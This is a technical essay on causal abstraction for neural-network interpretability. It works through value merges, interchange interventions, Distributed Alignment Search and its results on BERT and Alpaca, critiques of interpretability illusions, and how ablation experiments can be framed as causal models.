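We rename Y as W and keep its values, and we rename X as Z and merge both of its values into True. Setting X to 0 makes Y equal 2, and setting X to 1 makes Y equal 3. Both interventions translate to setting Z to True, so the high-level model would have to make W equal both 2 and 3 after the same intervention, which no model can do.

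Geiger and colleagues' preprint derives the failure differently, using constructive translation, a procedure for building a high-level model from any alignment. A high-level variable may keep its current value if some matching low-level setting satisfies the equations for its group. Otherwise, it must take a different value. W can keep the value 2 because X could be 0, and it can keep the value 3 because X could be 1. The equation for W therefore becomes W = W, which every value satisfies.

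The resulting model has two solutions, (True, 2) and (True, 3), whereas the original has only X = 0, Y = 2. The recipe has removed the constraint that came from the dependence on X. A bijective translation never fails this way, because it never merges values.

Geiger and colleagues leave a general condition for when the recipe works to future work. For a value merge on a finite acyclic model, with total maps, the condition is short:

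For every variable X, if two settings of the other variables have the same translation, the values that F_X returns for them must also have the same translation.

The condition is necessary because we can fix every variable except X, first at one setting and then at the other. Both interventions have the same translation, so the high-level model gives X the same value in both cases. The condition is sufficient because it lets us define a high-level mechanism for X by choosing any low-level setting with the right translation, applying F_X, and translating the result. Computing the values in causal order then gives matching solutions.

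The parity program meets the condition, and the preprint's example violates it. We could repair the example by also merging 2 and 3, but the new model, though correct, would contain no information.

### Are two pairs alike?

A neural network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand meets the condition on a less trivial task, hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if both pairs contain equal objects or both contain unequal objects, and False otherwise. For example, "triangle, triangle; square, square" is True and "triangle, triangle; triangle, square" is False. Psychologists have long used such tasks to study how people and animals reason about relations.

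A simple algorithm solves the task by testing equality three times:

```
Y1 = (X1 = X2)        Y2 = (X3 = X4)        Z = (Y1 = Y2)
```

The network represents each object by two numbers: (0.012, −0.301) for a pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for a square and (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle, so four objects fill eight input neurons. Geiger gives weights for the rest of the network in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, a code notebook that accompanies the paper.

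The first hidden layer subtracts the codes of the objects in each pair from each other. If a and b are the codes in the left pair, four neurons hold the two entries of ReLU(a − b) and the two entries of ReLU(b − a). Four more neurons do the same for the right pair. Let p be the sum of the first four neurons and q the sum of the last four. If the left pair is a pentagon and a square, p is 0.824 + 0.757 = 1.581. If its objects are equal, all four neurons are 0, so p is 0.

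The second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output layer combines them into a score for the answer False:

score = |p − q| − 0.999999 · (p + q)

The score for True is always 0, apart from a tiny positive constant that breaks ties.

| Input | p | q | Score for False | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| triangle, triangle; square, square | 0 | 0 | 0 | True |
| triangle, triangle; triangle, square | 0 | 1.617 | 0.0000016 | False |
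| pentagon, square; triangle, triangle | 1.581 | 0 | 0.0000016 | False |
| pentagon, square; square, triangle | 1.581 | 1.617 | −3.162 | True |

If exactly one of p and q is 0, |p − q| equals p + q and the score is slightly positive. If neither is 0, |p − q| is less than p + q by twice the smaller of p and q, so the score is negative. The answer therefore depends only on which of p and q are 0.

The output labels in the published paper are reversed. Geiger and colleagues call the first output "True" and take the answer to be True when that output is larger. By their formula, the first output is larger exactly when one pair is equal and the other is not, so the correct answer is False. The notebook labels the outputs correctly and also adds the constant that breaks the tie when both pairs are equal.

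With the labels corrected, the alignment is:

| High-level variable | Low-level group | Map |
|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3, X4 | Two input neurons each | Code of a shape → that shape |
| Y1 | First four neurons of the first hidden layer | All 0 → True, other values that occur → False |
| Y2 | Last four neurons of the first hidden layer | The same |
| Z | Both outputs | Whichever answer has the higher score |
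| None | Second hidden layer | None |

We use all three operations here by dropping eight neurons, merging the remaining eighteen into seven variables, and merging those variables' values. With three shapes, each group of four hidden neurons can take seven settings, one for equal objects and one for each of the six ordered pairs of unequal objects. The value merge maps the six unequal settings to False.

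This merge is safe because the later layers respond in the same way to all six unequal settings. For example, suppose the input is "triangle, triangle; triangle, square", and we overwrite the first four neurons with the values they have for a pentagon and a square. Then p is 1.581, q is 1.617, and the network's output changes from False to True. In the algorithm, Y1 becomes False, Y2 is already False, and so Z becomes True. Any of the other five unequal settings would have the same effect.

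For each of the 81 inputs, we can leave each of the two groups of hidden neurons alone or give it one of seven settings, which makes 81 × 8 × 8 = 5,184 cases. The algorithm and the network agree in all of them, since the argument about p and q covers every case. Geiger also tested the network on 2,048 generated interventions, using twenty objects instead of three, and reports an accuracy of 1.00.

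The maps must be partial for the abstraction to hold. Suppose p is 1.617 and someone sets the last four neurons to tiny values that add up to 0.0000005. The score for False is then about 0.0000006, so the network treats the right pair as equal. If the map sent every non-zero setting to "unequal", the algorithm would output True and the abstraction would fail. No pair of these shapes produces such small differences, so the alignment leaves those values unmapped.

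### The larger of two numbers

The small network that returns the larger of two positive inputs seems to allow an equally natural abstraction, which compares the inputs and then copies the larger one. Geiger and colleagues derive this algorithm from the network using the three operations. The hidden neurons are Y1 = ReLU(X1 − X2), Y2 = ReLU(X2 − X1) and Y3 = ReLU(X1 + X2), and the output Z is half their sum.

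The abstraction has two steps, both of them sound. The first drops Y3. Since both inputs are positive, Y3 is their sum, and the output becomes Z = (Y1 + Y2 + X1 + X2) / 2. The second merges Y1 and Y2 into one variable whose value is a pair of numbers.

Finally, they replace the pair with a bit B:

```
B = 1 if X1 ≥ X2, and 0 otherwise
Z = X1 if B = 1, and X2 if B = 0
```

The printed test for translating a pair into a bit is y1 ≥ 0. This is always true for values that the network produces, because ReLU never returns a negative number, so the bit would always be 1. The test y2 = 0 gives the intended bit, since Y2 is 0 exactly when X1 is at least X2.

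With this correction, the bit model returns the right output for every input. But it fails when we overwrite the pair. On the input (1, 3), the neurons Y1 and Y2 hold (0, 2). On the input (3, 1) they hold (2, 0), and on (5, 1) they hold (4, 0). We can run the network on (1, 3) and overwrite the neurons with each of these other pairs:

| Y1, Y2 | Network's output | B | Bit model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
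| (0, 2), no change | (0 + 2 + 4) / 2 = 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | (2 + 0 + 4) / 2 = 3 | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 0) | (4 + 0 + 4) / 2 = 4 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, we set the pair to a value that means the first input is larger, but the network still returned the second input. Changing the high-level rule for Z wouldn't help, because no rule that uses only the inputs and B can return both rows' outputs. The inputs are the same in both rows, and the pairs (2, 0) and (4, 0) both translate to B = 1, but the outputs are 3 and 4.

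Geiger and colleagues present the bit model as a constructive abstraction of the network, but by this arithmetic it matches the network when we intervene on the inputs or the output, not when we intervene on the pair. The description "compare the two inputs, then copy the larger one" is therefore wrong about how this network gets its answer, at least if Y1 and Y2 are supposed to hold the comparison.

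A different value merge does work. The output depends on Y1 and Y2 only through their sum, so we can merge all pairs with the same sum G:

```
G = |X1 − X2|
Z = (G + X1 + X2) / 2
```

The pairs (0, 2) and (2, 0) both become G = 2, and the output is 3 in both cases. The pair (4, 0) becomes G = 4, and the output is 4. The network computes the gap between its inputs, adds it to their total and halves the result. Y1 and Y2 also indicate which input is larger, but the network does not use that information.

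Soft interventions could make the bit model work for inputs that differ. To set B to 1, we would replace the neurons' rules with Y1 = X1 − X2 and Y2 = 0, and the network would return X1. To set B to 0, we would use Y1 = 0 and Y2 = X2 − X1, and it would return X2. On the input (1, 3), setting B to 1 makes Y1 equal to −2, which a ReLU neuron never produces. The edit also has to compute the difference between the inputs, so the edit, rather than the network, carries out part of the algorithm. An alignment excludes such edits because it translates only hard interventions.

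### How far to merge

The condition for merging values limits how much detail we can discard, but it doesn't require us to discard any. In the network that returns the larger input, we could keep the full pair (Y1, Y2) and still have a constructive abstraction, so we need another reason to prefer the gap G.

Geiger and colleagues connect this choice to a 1992 example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. The target's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being crimson, because it includes everything that matters to the pigeon and nothing else. Yablo calls such a cause proportional to its effect. Saying that the target's being crimson caused the peck would wrongly suggest that the pigeon wouldn't have pecked at another shade of red, such as scarlet.

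Crimson and scarlet have the same effect on whether the pigeon pecks, so we can merge them into a single value, red. We can't merge red with blue, because the pigeon pecks at red but not at blue.

The same reasoning applies to the three descriptions of the network's neurons. On the input (1, 3), "the neurons held (0, 2)" is too specific, since (2, 0) would have led to the same output. "The second input was larger" is too coarse, because the output depends on the size of the difference. "The gap was 2" is proportional. In the equality network, "the left pair was unequal" is likewise better than "the left pair was a pentagon and a square".

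A proportional description merges values as far as the condition allows. Constructive abstraction doesn't require this, so a model with a separate value for every shade of red also meets the condition. Proportionality is a further standard for a good explanation, and it depends on the effect we want to explain. If a pigeon pecks harder at brighter shades of red, "red" is too coarse to explain how hard it pecks, but not too coarse to explain whether it pecks.

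### Sorting a list

Geiger and colleagues abstract bubble sort to show that the theory also covers cycles and infinitely many variables. Bubble sort passes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. They write the algorithm as a causal model with infinitely many rows. The top row holds the input, and each later row holds the list after one more pass. Other variables record the comparisons and the item that each pass carries along. Unused positions hold a blank symbol, so the model accepts lists of any length.

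They begin by dropping the comparisons and the carried items. Each row now follows directly from the row above. The largest item so far moves along the list, so after one pass each position holds

new x_i = min( x_(i+1), max(x_1, …, x_i) )

and the last position holds the largest item. (The published formula uses the new value of the previous position in place of the largest item so far. On the list 3, 1, 2 it puts a 1 in both of the first two positions.) Starting from 3, 2, 1, the rows are:

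```
3  2  1
2  1  3
1  2  3
1  2  3
```

and every later row is the same.

Next, they merge each column below the top row into one variable, whose value is the whole history of that position. For this list, the first position has the history 2, 1, 1, 1, … and the second has 1, 2, 2, 2, …. The model is now cyclic because these two histories depend on each other. The first position's value in one row depends on the second position's value in the row above, and vice versa.

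Finally, they merge all histories that settle at the same value. The history 2, 1, 1, 1, … becomes 1, and the three histories together become the sorted list 1, 2, 3.

We can see why the results are sorted lists by asking which lists a pass leaves unchanged. With three positions, such a list satisfies:

```
x1 = min(x2, x1)
x2 = min(x3, max(x1, x2))
x3 = max(x1, x2, x3)
```

The first equation holds only if x1 is at most x2. When it does, the second holds only if x2 is at most x3. Conversely, any sorted list satisfies all three equations, so the solutions of this cyclic system are exactly the sorted lists. The equations don't determine which numbers the list contains, so Geiger and colleagues keep the input variables in their final model, where the input 3, 2, 1 leads only to 1, 2, 3.

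As with the bit model, the last merge is right about inputs but would fail under interventions on the merged variables. Suppose the input is 3, 2, 1 and we fix the entire history of the first position:

| History we impose on the first position | Where the other two positions settle |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 1 and 3 |
| 9, 0, 0, 0, … | 3 and 9 |

Both histories settle at 0, so the value merge treats them as the same. But in the second case, the 9 moves along the list before the first position changes to 0, and the other positions end up with different values.

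The published definition never tests this case in the original model. A hard intervention sets only finitely many variables, and a history contains infinitely many, so no intervention can set a whole group. The final model therefore gives the program's correct output for each input, but it does not reliably describe how one position affects another.

### Abstract interpretation

Computer scientists were merging the values of program variables long before anyone applied causal models to neural networks. Software that checks other programs for errors can't try every input, but it can run a program on properties of numbers instead of specific numbers. For program A, it might start with "X1 odd, X2 even, X3 odd" and compute that S is odd and T is even, which covers infinitely many inputs. Patrick and Radhia Cousot gave this technique a general theory, abstract interpretation, in 1977.

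Abstract interpretation uses one map from numbers to properties and another from each property back to all the numbers that have it. Geiger and colleagues identify these maps with τ and its inverse. They describe abstract interpretation as a special case of constructive abstraction in which the models are acyclic and each group contains a single variable. The parity program fits this description.

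Many program analyses don't fit constructive abstraction, because they allow uncertain answers. Suppose a checker records only the sign of each number. When it adds a positive and a negative number, it records the result as "unknown" and continues. An alignment would need a map from numbers to signs that reaches "unknown", but no individual number has that sign.

The two theories also require different kinds of agreement. An analysis is sound if its answer includes everything the program might do, even if it includes more. A constructive abstraction must match the low-level model exactly. If a checker returns "unknown" when asked whether a divisor could be zero, a programmer can add a test and be safe. The same result would be much less useful to someone who wants to know how a network reached its output.

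## Interchange interventions and degrees of agreement

The handcrafted equality network matches its algorithm only because the alignment does not map most neuron values to values in the algorithm. If an experimenter sets the neurons to one of these unmapped values, the algorithm does not specify what should happen. For a trained network, researchers don't know in advance which neuron values correspond to values in an algorithm.

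An interchange intervention gets around this by taking the values from the network itself. It needs a base input and a source input:

1. Run the model on the source and record the values of some target variables.
2. Run the model on the base, but overwrite the target variables with the recorded values.
3. Read the output.

The Stanford AI Lab researchers give an example for an algorithm that works like program A. The base input is 1, 3, 5, so S is 4 and the output is 9. The source input is 4, 5, 6, so S is 9. Copying S from the source run into the base run changes the output to 9 + 5 = 14. To test whether a group of neurons in a network plays the role of S, we run the network on the same two inputs and copy the group's values from the source run into the base run. An output of 14 is some evidence that the group plays that role.

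If the neurons actually hold S', as in program B, the output is 1 + 11 = 12, so this pair of inputs exposes the mistake. It would go undetected with 4, 5, 8 as the source, for example, because both programs would return 14.

In symbols, an interchange intervention is the hard intervention

IntInv(M, ⟨s₁, …, s_k⟩, ⟨X₁, …, X_k⟩) = the union of Proj_Xⱼ( Solve(M_sⱼ) ) for j = 1, …, k

where the sⱼ are source inputs and the Xⱼ are separate sets of variables, none of them inputs. With two sources, an experimenter can copy the first equality from one input and the second equality from another. Many researchers call the same operation activation patching, and Geiger and colleagues propose to treat the terms as synonyms.

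### Recursive and distributed forms

In a recursive interchange intervention, the run that supplies the values has itself undergone an interchange intervention. This isolates one route by which a variable affects the output. Consider a program with two routes from S to T:

```
S = X1 + X2        R = S + X3        T = S × R
```

On the base 1, 1, 1, S is 2, R is 3 and T is 6. On the source 2, 3, 0, S is 5. A plain interchange intervention on S makes R equal 6 and T equal 30, but this change in T combines the direct effect of S with its effect through R. To isolate the effect through R, we run the base with S = 5 and record R = 6. Then we run the base again, leave S at 2 and overwrite R with 6, which makes T equal 2 × 6 = 12. Path patching, a common interpretability experiment, relies on this construction.

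A distributed interchange intervention copies a quantity that is spread over several neurons. It translates the neurons into new variables, copies some of those, and translates back. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a version of the network that stores two bits at an angle of 20 degrees:

```
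H1 = 0.940·X1 − 0.342·X2
H2 = 0.342·X1 + 0.940·X2
O  = H1 + H2 − 1.8
```

The network's answer is True if O is positive, which happens only when both bits are 1. The proposed algorithm stores the first bit in V1 and the second in V2 and returns "V1 and V2".

As before, overwriting a single neuron damages both bits. If we align V1 with H1 and copy from the source (1, 1) to the base (0, 1), O is −0.262 and the network outputs False, but the algorithm outputs True.

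The remedy is again to change only the component that holds the first bit, here along u = (0.940, 0.342). Its new value now comes from the source. If h_b and h_s are the neurons' activity on the base and the source, the edit is

new h = h_b + ((h_s − h_b) · u) u

O is then about 0.08, and the answer is True. For a variable that occupies several dimensions, the same formula applies to each of several perpendicular directions.

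### Filling in the alignment

An alignment requires a map from neuron values to high-level values. With interchange interventions, the experimenter only has to choose which neurons correspond to each variable and how to translate the inputs, and the map follows from those choices. Both models run on the same input, and the map sends the values of the chosen neurons to the value that the algorithm's variable takes on that input. The map is undefined for neuron values that no input produces. The maps for the hidden neurons in the equality network are built this way.

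This recipe fails when two inputs produce the same neuron values but different high-level values. Suppose we align the gap between two numbers with the single neuron Y1 = ReLU(X1 − X2) in the network that returns the larger input. On the inputs (1, 3) and (1, 9), Y1 is 0, but the gaps are 2 and 8. The map would have to send 0 to both 2 and 8, so the abstraction fails for this alignment even without interventions.

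Such conflicts are easy to avoid by accident. The four possible inputs of the two-bit network give H1 four different values, so any labels would be consistent. Real-valued neurons seldom take exactly the same value twice. Filling in the map without a conflict is therefore weak evidence, and most of the testing has to come from the interventions.

The equality task with three shapes has 3⁴ = 81 inputs. To test one intermediate variable, we need every combination of a base and a source, or 81² = 6,561 pairs. To test both variables at once, we need every combination of a base and two sources, or 81³ = 531,441 triples.

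Many of these tests are redundant because different sources put the same values into the neurons, so 5,184 cases were enough to check the handcrafted network. Shortcuts like this require knowing the network well. With twenty objects instead of three, there are 160,000 inputs and over 25 billion pairs for a single variable, so researchers normally test a sample.

### Scoring partial agreement

Trained networks rarely match a simple algorithm on every test. Geiger and colleagues therefore define approximate transformation, which replaces the yes-or-no condition with a number. The maps τ and ω stay as before, and the researcher makes three further choices:

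- a function Sim that compares two total settings of the high-level model,
- a probability distribution P over the low-level interventions that ω translates,
- a statistic, such as the mean, that summarizes the comparisons.

The score is the statistic of

Sim( τ(Solve(M_i)), Solve(M*_ω(i)) )

when i is drawn from P. The two arguments are the two sides of the equation for exact transformation.

The paper's example pairs a model that adds two whole numbers with a coarser one that adds only multiples of ten. Both τ and ω round every number down to a multiple of ten. (The published formula writes this rounding with %, which the paper elsewhere uses for remainders.) For 17 + 25, adding first gives 42, which rounds down to 40, but rounding first gives 10 + 20 = 30.

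The error is 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. A last digit of 0 never causes a carry, a 1 causes one only with a 9, a 2 only with an 8 or a 9, and so on, so 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 of the 100 pairs of digits carry. If all pairs are equally likely, the mean error is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5.

A different choice for any of the three ingredients gives another score for the same two models:

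| What we measure | Inputs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | All last digits equally likely | 4.5 |
| Largest error | All last digits | 10 |
| Share of exact matches | All last digits equally likely | 55% |
| Mean error | Last digits from 0 to 4 | 0 |
| Mean error | Both numbers end in 9 | 10 |

The coarse model is useless for a shop whose prices all end in 9 and exact for one whose prices never end in a digit above 4. The largest error, which Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern used in their 2019 account of approximate abstraction, can be calculated without a distribution but may come from a case that hardly ever occurs. Geiger and colleagues prefer to let the choice depend on the use. For example, a safety case may require perfect agreement on some inputs but allow errors on others.

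They call one model an η-approximate abstraction of another if the score is above a cutoff η. This suits a Sim that measures similarity, but if Sim measures error, as in the addition example, the score has to be below the cutoff.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

The most common score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which both models give the same output. It is an approximate transformation in which Sim is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the mean. If the base and source inputs are always the same, the interventions change nothing, and the score measures ordinary input-output agreement.

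The two-bit network gives the right answer on all four inputs. With V1 aligned to the neuron H1, there are 4 × 4 = 16 interchange interventions, one for each pair of base and source inputs. The network and the causal model disagree only when the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), so the interchange intervention accuracy is 15/16, even though H1 mixes the two bits.

This looks less impressive next to an experimenter who copies nothing. The algorithm's output usually stays the same after the intervention, so leaving the network alone already gives the right output for 12 of the 16 pairs. The picture changes again if we count only the pairs where copying should make a difference:

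| Pairs we count | Copying H1 | Copying nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 94% | 75% |
| The 4 where the algorithm's output changes | 75% | 0% |
| The 2 where it changes from False to True | 50% | 0% |

An accuracy therefore means little without the distribution of tests and a baseline. Copying the component along u gives 100% in every row.

A perfect score shows that interventions using values copied from the tested inputs have the same effect on the final output in both models. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reads it as showing that all possible interventions have the same effect, which is right if "possible" and "effect" are restricted in this way. In the two-bit network, turning the direction u by 3 degrees either way still gives the right output for all 16 pairs, because the output depends only on whether O is positive. The score stays perfect even though the copied quantity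 is no longer exactly the first bit.

### Distributed Alignment Search

Researchers have to find the right direction, and trying alignments one by one soon becomes impractical. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues estimated that testing them all would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years. Their method, Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), took 502 seconds on the same task and wasn't restricted to whole neurons.

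DAS learns a rotation of the neurons in one layer. The researcher chooses the layer, the algorithm and the number of rotated dimensions for each of its variables. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a base and one or more sources at random.
2. Perform the interchange intervention on the algorithm to find the output it predicts.
3. Rotate the network's activity for each input, copy the chosen dimensions from source to base, and rotate back.
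4. Measure how much probability the network now gives to the predicted output, and adjust the rotation to increase it.

The network's weights never change. Step 4 uses probabilities rather than accuracy because a tiny change to the rotation usually leaves accuracy the same, so the gradient would usually be zero and gradient descent could not improve the rotation.

The first experiment used the hierarchical equality task again, but with a trained network instead of a handcrafted one. The network had three layers and represented objects by random vectors. It learned from 1.92 million examples and then answered every test example correctly, including ones with new objects. For each of three candidate algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly, Geiger and colleagues trained the rotation on 640,000 counterfactual examples. One computes both equalities as intermediate steps, another computes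 only the left one, and a third stores the identity of the first object and leaves the rest to the final step.

In the first hidden layer, the accuracies were:

| Method | Both equalities | Left equality | First object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 8 of 16 dimensions per variable | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| DAS, 16 of 32 dimensions per variable | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Search over groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
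| Whole neurons closest to the DAS rotation | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Chance is about 0.50, so the network computes equality early and doesn't pass on the first object separately. Interventions on whole neurons would have missed this structure. The result also depends on the layer, and by the third layer even DAS found almost nothing.

These numbers are the best of three runs, measured on the examples used to train the rotation. Selecting the best run makes sense if the question is whether a good alignment exists. An alignment that works for both equalities should also work for the left one alone, since we can ignore the right one. Yet in the table, DAS with 16 neurons scored 1.00 for both and only 0.90 for the left. If both scores describe the same trained network, the search for the left equality missed a better alignment, and a low DAS score in general is only a lower bound on the best achievable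 score.

The second experiment used BERT, an early language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences in each pair differ in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", but a negation reverses the direction, so "not playing sitars" does not imply "not playing instruments". The candidate algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the differing word in the first sentence implies its replacement in the second. With 256 dimensions for each variable in the ninth layer, DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00.

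Geiger and colleagues then examined the 256 dimensions assigned to the relation between the words. Using a second rotation, they found a part of these dimensions that held the identity of a single word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The dimensions apparently stored the two words side by side, so copying both words also copied their relation. A perfect score for "taxi implies car" therefore didn't show that the network had computed this relation by the ninth layer. The same test on the equality network gave 0.51, about chance, which suggests that this network stored the equality without the objects.

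### A price range in Alpaca

DAS still required trying different numbers of dimensions. For a layer with 1,024 neurons, a complete search would mean 1,024 training runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the number of dimensions something that training can adjust. Their Boundless DAS gives every rotated dimension a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of it to copy from the source. For dimension k and a variable whose share runs from boundary b to boundary b', the weight is

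sigmoid((k − b) / β) × sigmoid((b' − k) / β)

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so dimensions between the boundaries have weights near 1 and the others have weights near 0. Training moves the boundaries and gradually shrinks β, which makes the edges sharper. For the final test, each weight is either 0 or 1.

Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt asked it to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms:

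| Intermediate variable | Accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| The same, plus: is it below the upper limit? | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the range | at most about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | at most about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two algorithms did as well as one could expect, since Alpaca's frequent wrong answers limit how closely it can match an algorithm that is always right. An intervention can occasionally correct one of Alpaca's errors, so a score can exceed 0.85. The two algorithms are also compatible, because removing the check on the upper limit turns the second into the first.

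The evidence against the other two is weaker. Wu and colleagues mostly searched text positions from the first digit of the price onward, and Alpaca had already processed both limits by then. It could have stored the range or its midpoint at an earlier position and retrieved it from there, in which case copying activity at later positions wouldn't change the stored value. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the search could easily have missed an alignment that exists.

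### Comparisons since 2023

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) applies DAS to networks that may keep track of numbers. It tests more strictly than earlier work by scoring the rotation on intervention data held out from training, but it still chooses the number of dimensions by trying several and keeping the best.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods on the same tasks and models. In the part on locating an algorithm's variables, DAS did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because DAS trains on the algorithm's predictions and sparse autoencoders do not. Still, the result counts against the hope that sparse autoencoders will find an algorithm's variables unaided.

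An intermediate score can also mean that an algorithm is right about some inputs and wrong about others. For example, a network might add X1 and X2 first on half of its inputs, and X2 and X3 first on the rest, so neither program A nor program B would score well on all inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, let different algorithms account for different inputs. On two toy tasks with a small version of GPT-2, the combination described the network more accurately than a single algorithm did. They also found that the more inputs an explanation covers, the lower its interchange intervention accuracy tends to be. Reporting both coverage and accuracy seems better than reporting an average that doesn't show where the algorithm fails.

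### When a copied value opens an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, object that a learned direction can change the output through a path that the network normally doesn't use. A network with three neurons is enough to show how:

```
A = X        C = 0        D = X
Y = A + 2·C
```

The output is always X, which reaches it through A. Neuron C is dormant, meaning it is 0 on every input, and D has no effect on the output.

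Now suppose we copy the component along the direction that combines C and D equally, from the source 7 to the base 3. In the base run, (C, D) is (0, 3), and in the source run it is (0, 7). The formula for a distributed interchange intervention adds 2 to each neuron, giving (2, 5). The output becomes 3 + 2 × 2 = 7, as if we had copied X itself. The algebra is the same for all other pairs of inputs, so the accuracy is 100%.

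The intervention did not change A, which normally carries the number. Copying C alone would have no effect because C is 0 in both runs, and copying D alone would have no effect either. Copying the direction that combines them works because D carries information about the number and C influences the output. DAS searches for any direction that produces the predicted outputs, so it could find this direction as easily as A.

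This brings back the difficulty that interchange interventions were supposed to remove. The copied component occurs on a real input, but no input produces the pair (2, 5). When we copy whole neurons, each copied group at least has a combination of values that some input produces, whereas copying a direction may leave the neurons with a combination that no input produces. This didn't happen in the two-bit network, because every combination of the two bits is itself an input.

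In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argue that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad, since it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They also argue that the illusions found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. A direction isn't suspect merely because part of it has no effect on the output. Suppose two neurons both copy X and the output depends on only one of them. Copying along their shared direction from a run where X is 7 into a run where X is 3 sets both neurons to 7. This combination also occurs without intervention, so the neuron that doesn't affect the output causes no problem.

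The reply answers only part of the objection, because the wrong neurons still get a perfect score in the example with A, C and D. Unlike in the harmless case, the intervention in that example activates a dormant neuron. A researcher can check for this by comparing the activity after an intervention with the activity that real inputs produce.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) takes up this comparison. Its version of DAS sets aside some dimensions for activity that doesn't affect behavior. The paper treats departures from normal activity as harmless if they stay within such dimensions, and as a threat to the explanation if they activate hidden pathways. It also adds a term to the training objective that keeps the altered activity closer to what the network produces on its own. In the three-neuron network, a term like this would favor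 copying A, which leaves C at 0.

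## What common interpretability experiments claim when written in this form

Many interpretability experiments don't start from an algorithm. A researcher might delete some neurons and see whether accuracy falls, or copy activity along a single connection. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that such an experiment still amounts to a claim that some high-level model abstracts the network, often one with only two or three variables. Roughly in order of how much they claim, the common experiments are:

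| Experiment | High-level model | Claim about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output test | Input and output | It returns these outputs |
| Ablation | Input, output and "part removed?" | Removing this part changes the output in this way |
| Circuit analysis | Input, output and "rest removed?" | What remains is enough for this behavior |
| Mediation analysis | Input → part → output | The input affects the output only through this part |
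| Path patching | A graph with or without a certain arrow | One part acts directly on another, or doesn't |
| Interchange interventions | An algorithm | This part plays the role of this variable |

Causal scrubbing is harder to place, because it uses a detailed algorithm but never intervenes on it.

### Inputs and outputs

An accuracy test uses a two-variable model, which treats the whole network as one step from input to output, so it can't distinguish programs A and B.

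LIME, a popular method from 2016, fits a simple model to a network's outputs near one input and scores it by the average distance between its outputs and the network's. Near the input (5, 3), the model "return the first number" perfectly matches the small network that returns the larger of two numbers, but it gives the wrong answer on (3, 7). Even near (5, 3), the match doesn't show how the network gets its answer, because LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks with the same outputs, however they compute them.

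The cause in a two-variable model can also lie outside the network. For example, the CEBaB benchmark concerns the effect of a restaurant's food quality on the star rating that a network predicts from a written review. If we leave the review and all the neurons out of the causal model, it has one arrow, from food quality to predicted rating.

### Removing a part

In an ablation, an experimenter replaces a part's activity with zeros, an average, random noise or activity from another input. The high-level model has an input X, an output Y, and a variable Z that is 1 if someone has removed the part:

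```
Y = the degraded answer for x       if Z = 1 and x is an affected input
Y = the network's normal answer     otherwise
```

For example, if removing a part should erase the concept "dog", the affected inputs are pictures of dogs and the degraded answers are bad captions.

The equation has no variable for what the part held before its removal. In the handcrafted equality network, setting the first four hidden neurons to 0 makes the left pair look equal, so the network returns True exactly when the right pair is equal. Now suppose another network uses four neurons to store the codes of the two left-hand objects and compares them only later. Setting these neurons to 0 gives both objects the same code, so the left pair again looks equal. Both networks therefore have the same high-level model:

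```
Z = 0:  Y = (X1 = X2) = (X3 = X4)
Z = 1:  Y = (X3 = X4)
```

The outer equals sign in the first line compares two truth values. The ablation shows that both networks use these neurons, but it doesn't show that one stores a difference and the other stores two objects. An interchange intervention can show this, because we can copy the first object's code by itself only in the network that stores it separately.

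Geiger and colleagues claim that the three-variable model is an exact transformation if and only if the ablation produces the degraded behavior. This is slightly too strong, because their translation sets Z to 0 whenever the part has the value that the input normally produces. If the left pair is equal, the four neurons are already 0, so ablating them leaves the translated Z at 0, while the high-level intervention sets Z to 1. The total settings therefore differ even though the outputs agree. Comparing only outputs avoids the problem.

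The result of an intervention also depends on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron N is 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the rest, and the output is |N|, which is 1 on every input. Setting N to 0, which is also its average, changes the output to 0 and makes N look informative. Replacing N with its value on a random input leaves the output at 1.

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, recommends this last kind of replacement, called a resampling ablation. Its reason is that people who call a part unimportant usually mean that its activity carries no relevant information about the input, not that the network would work just as well without it.

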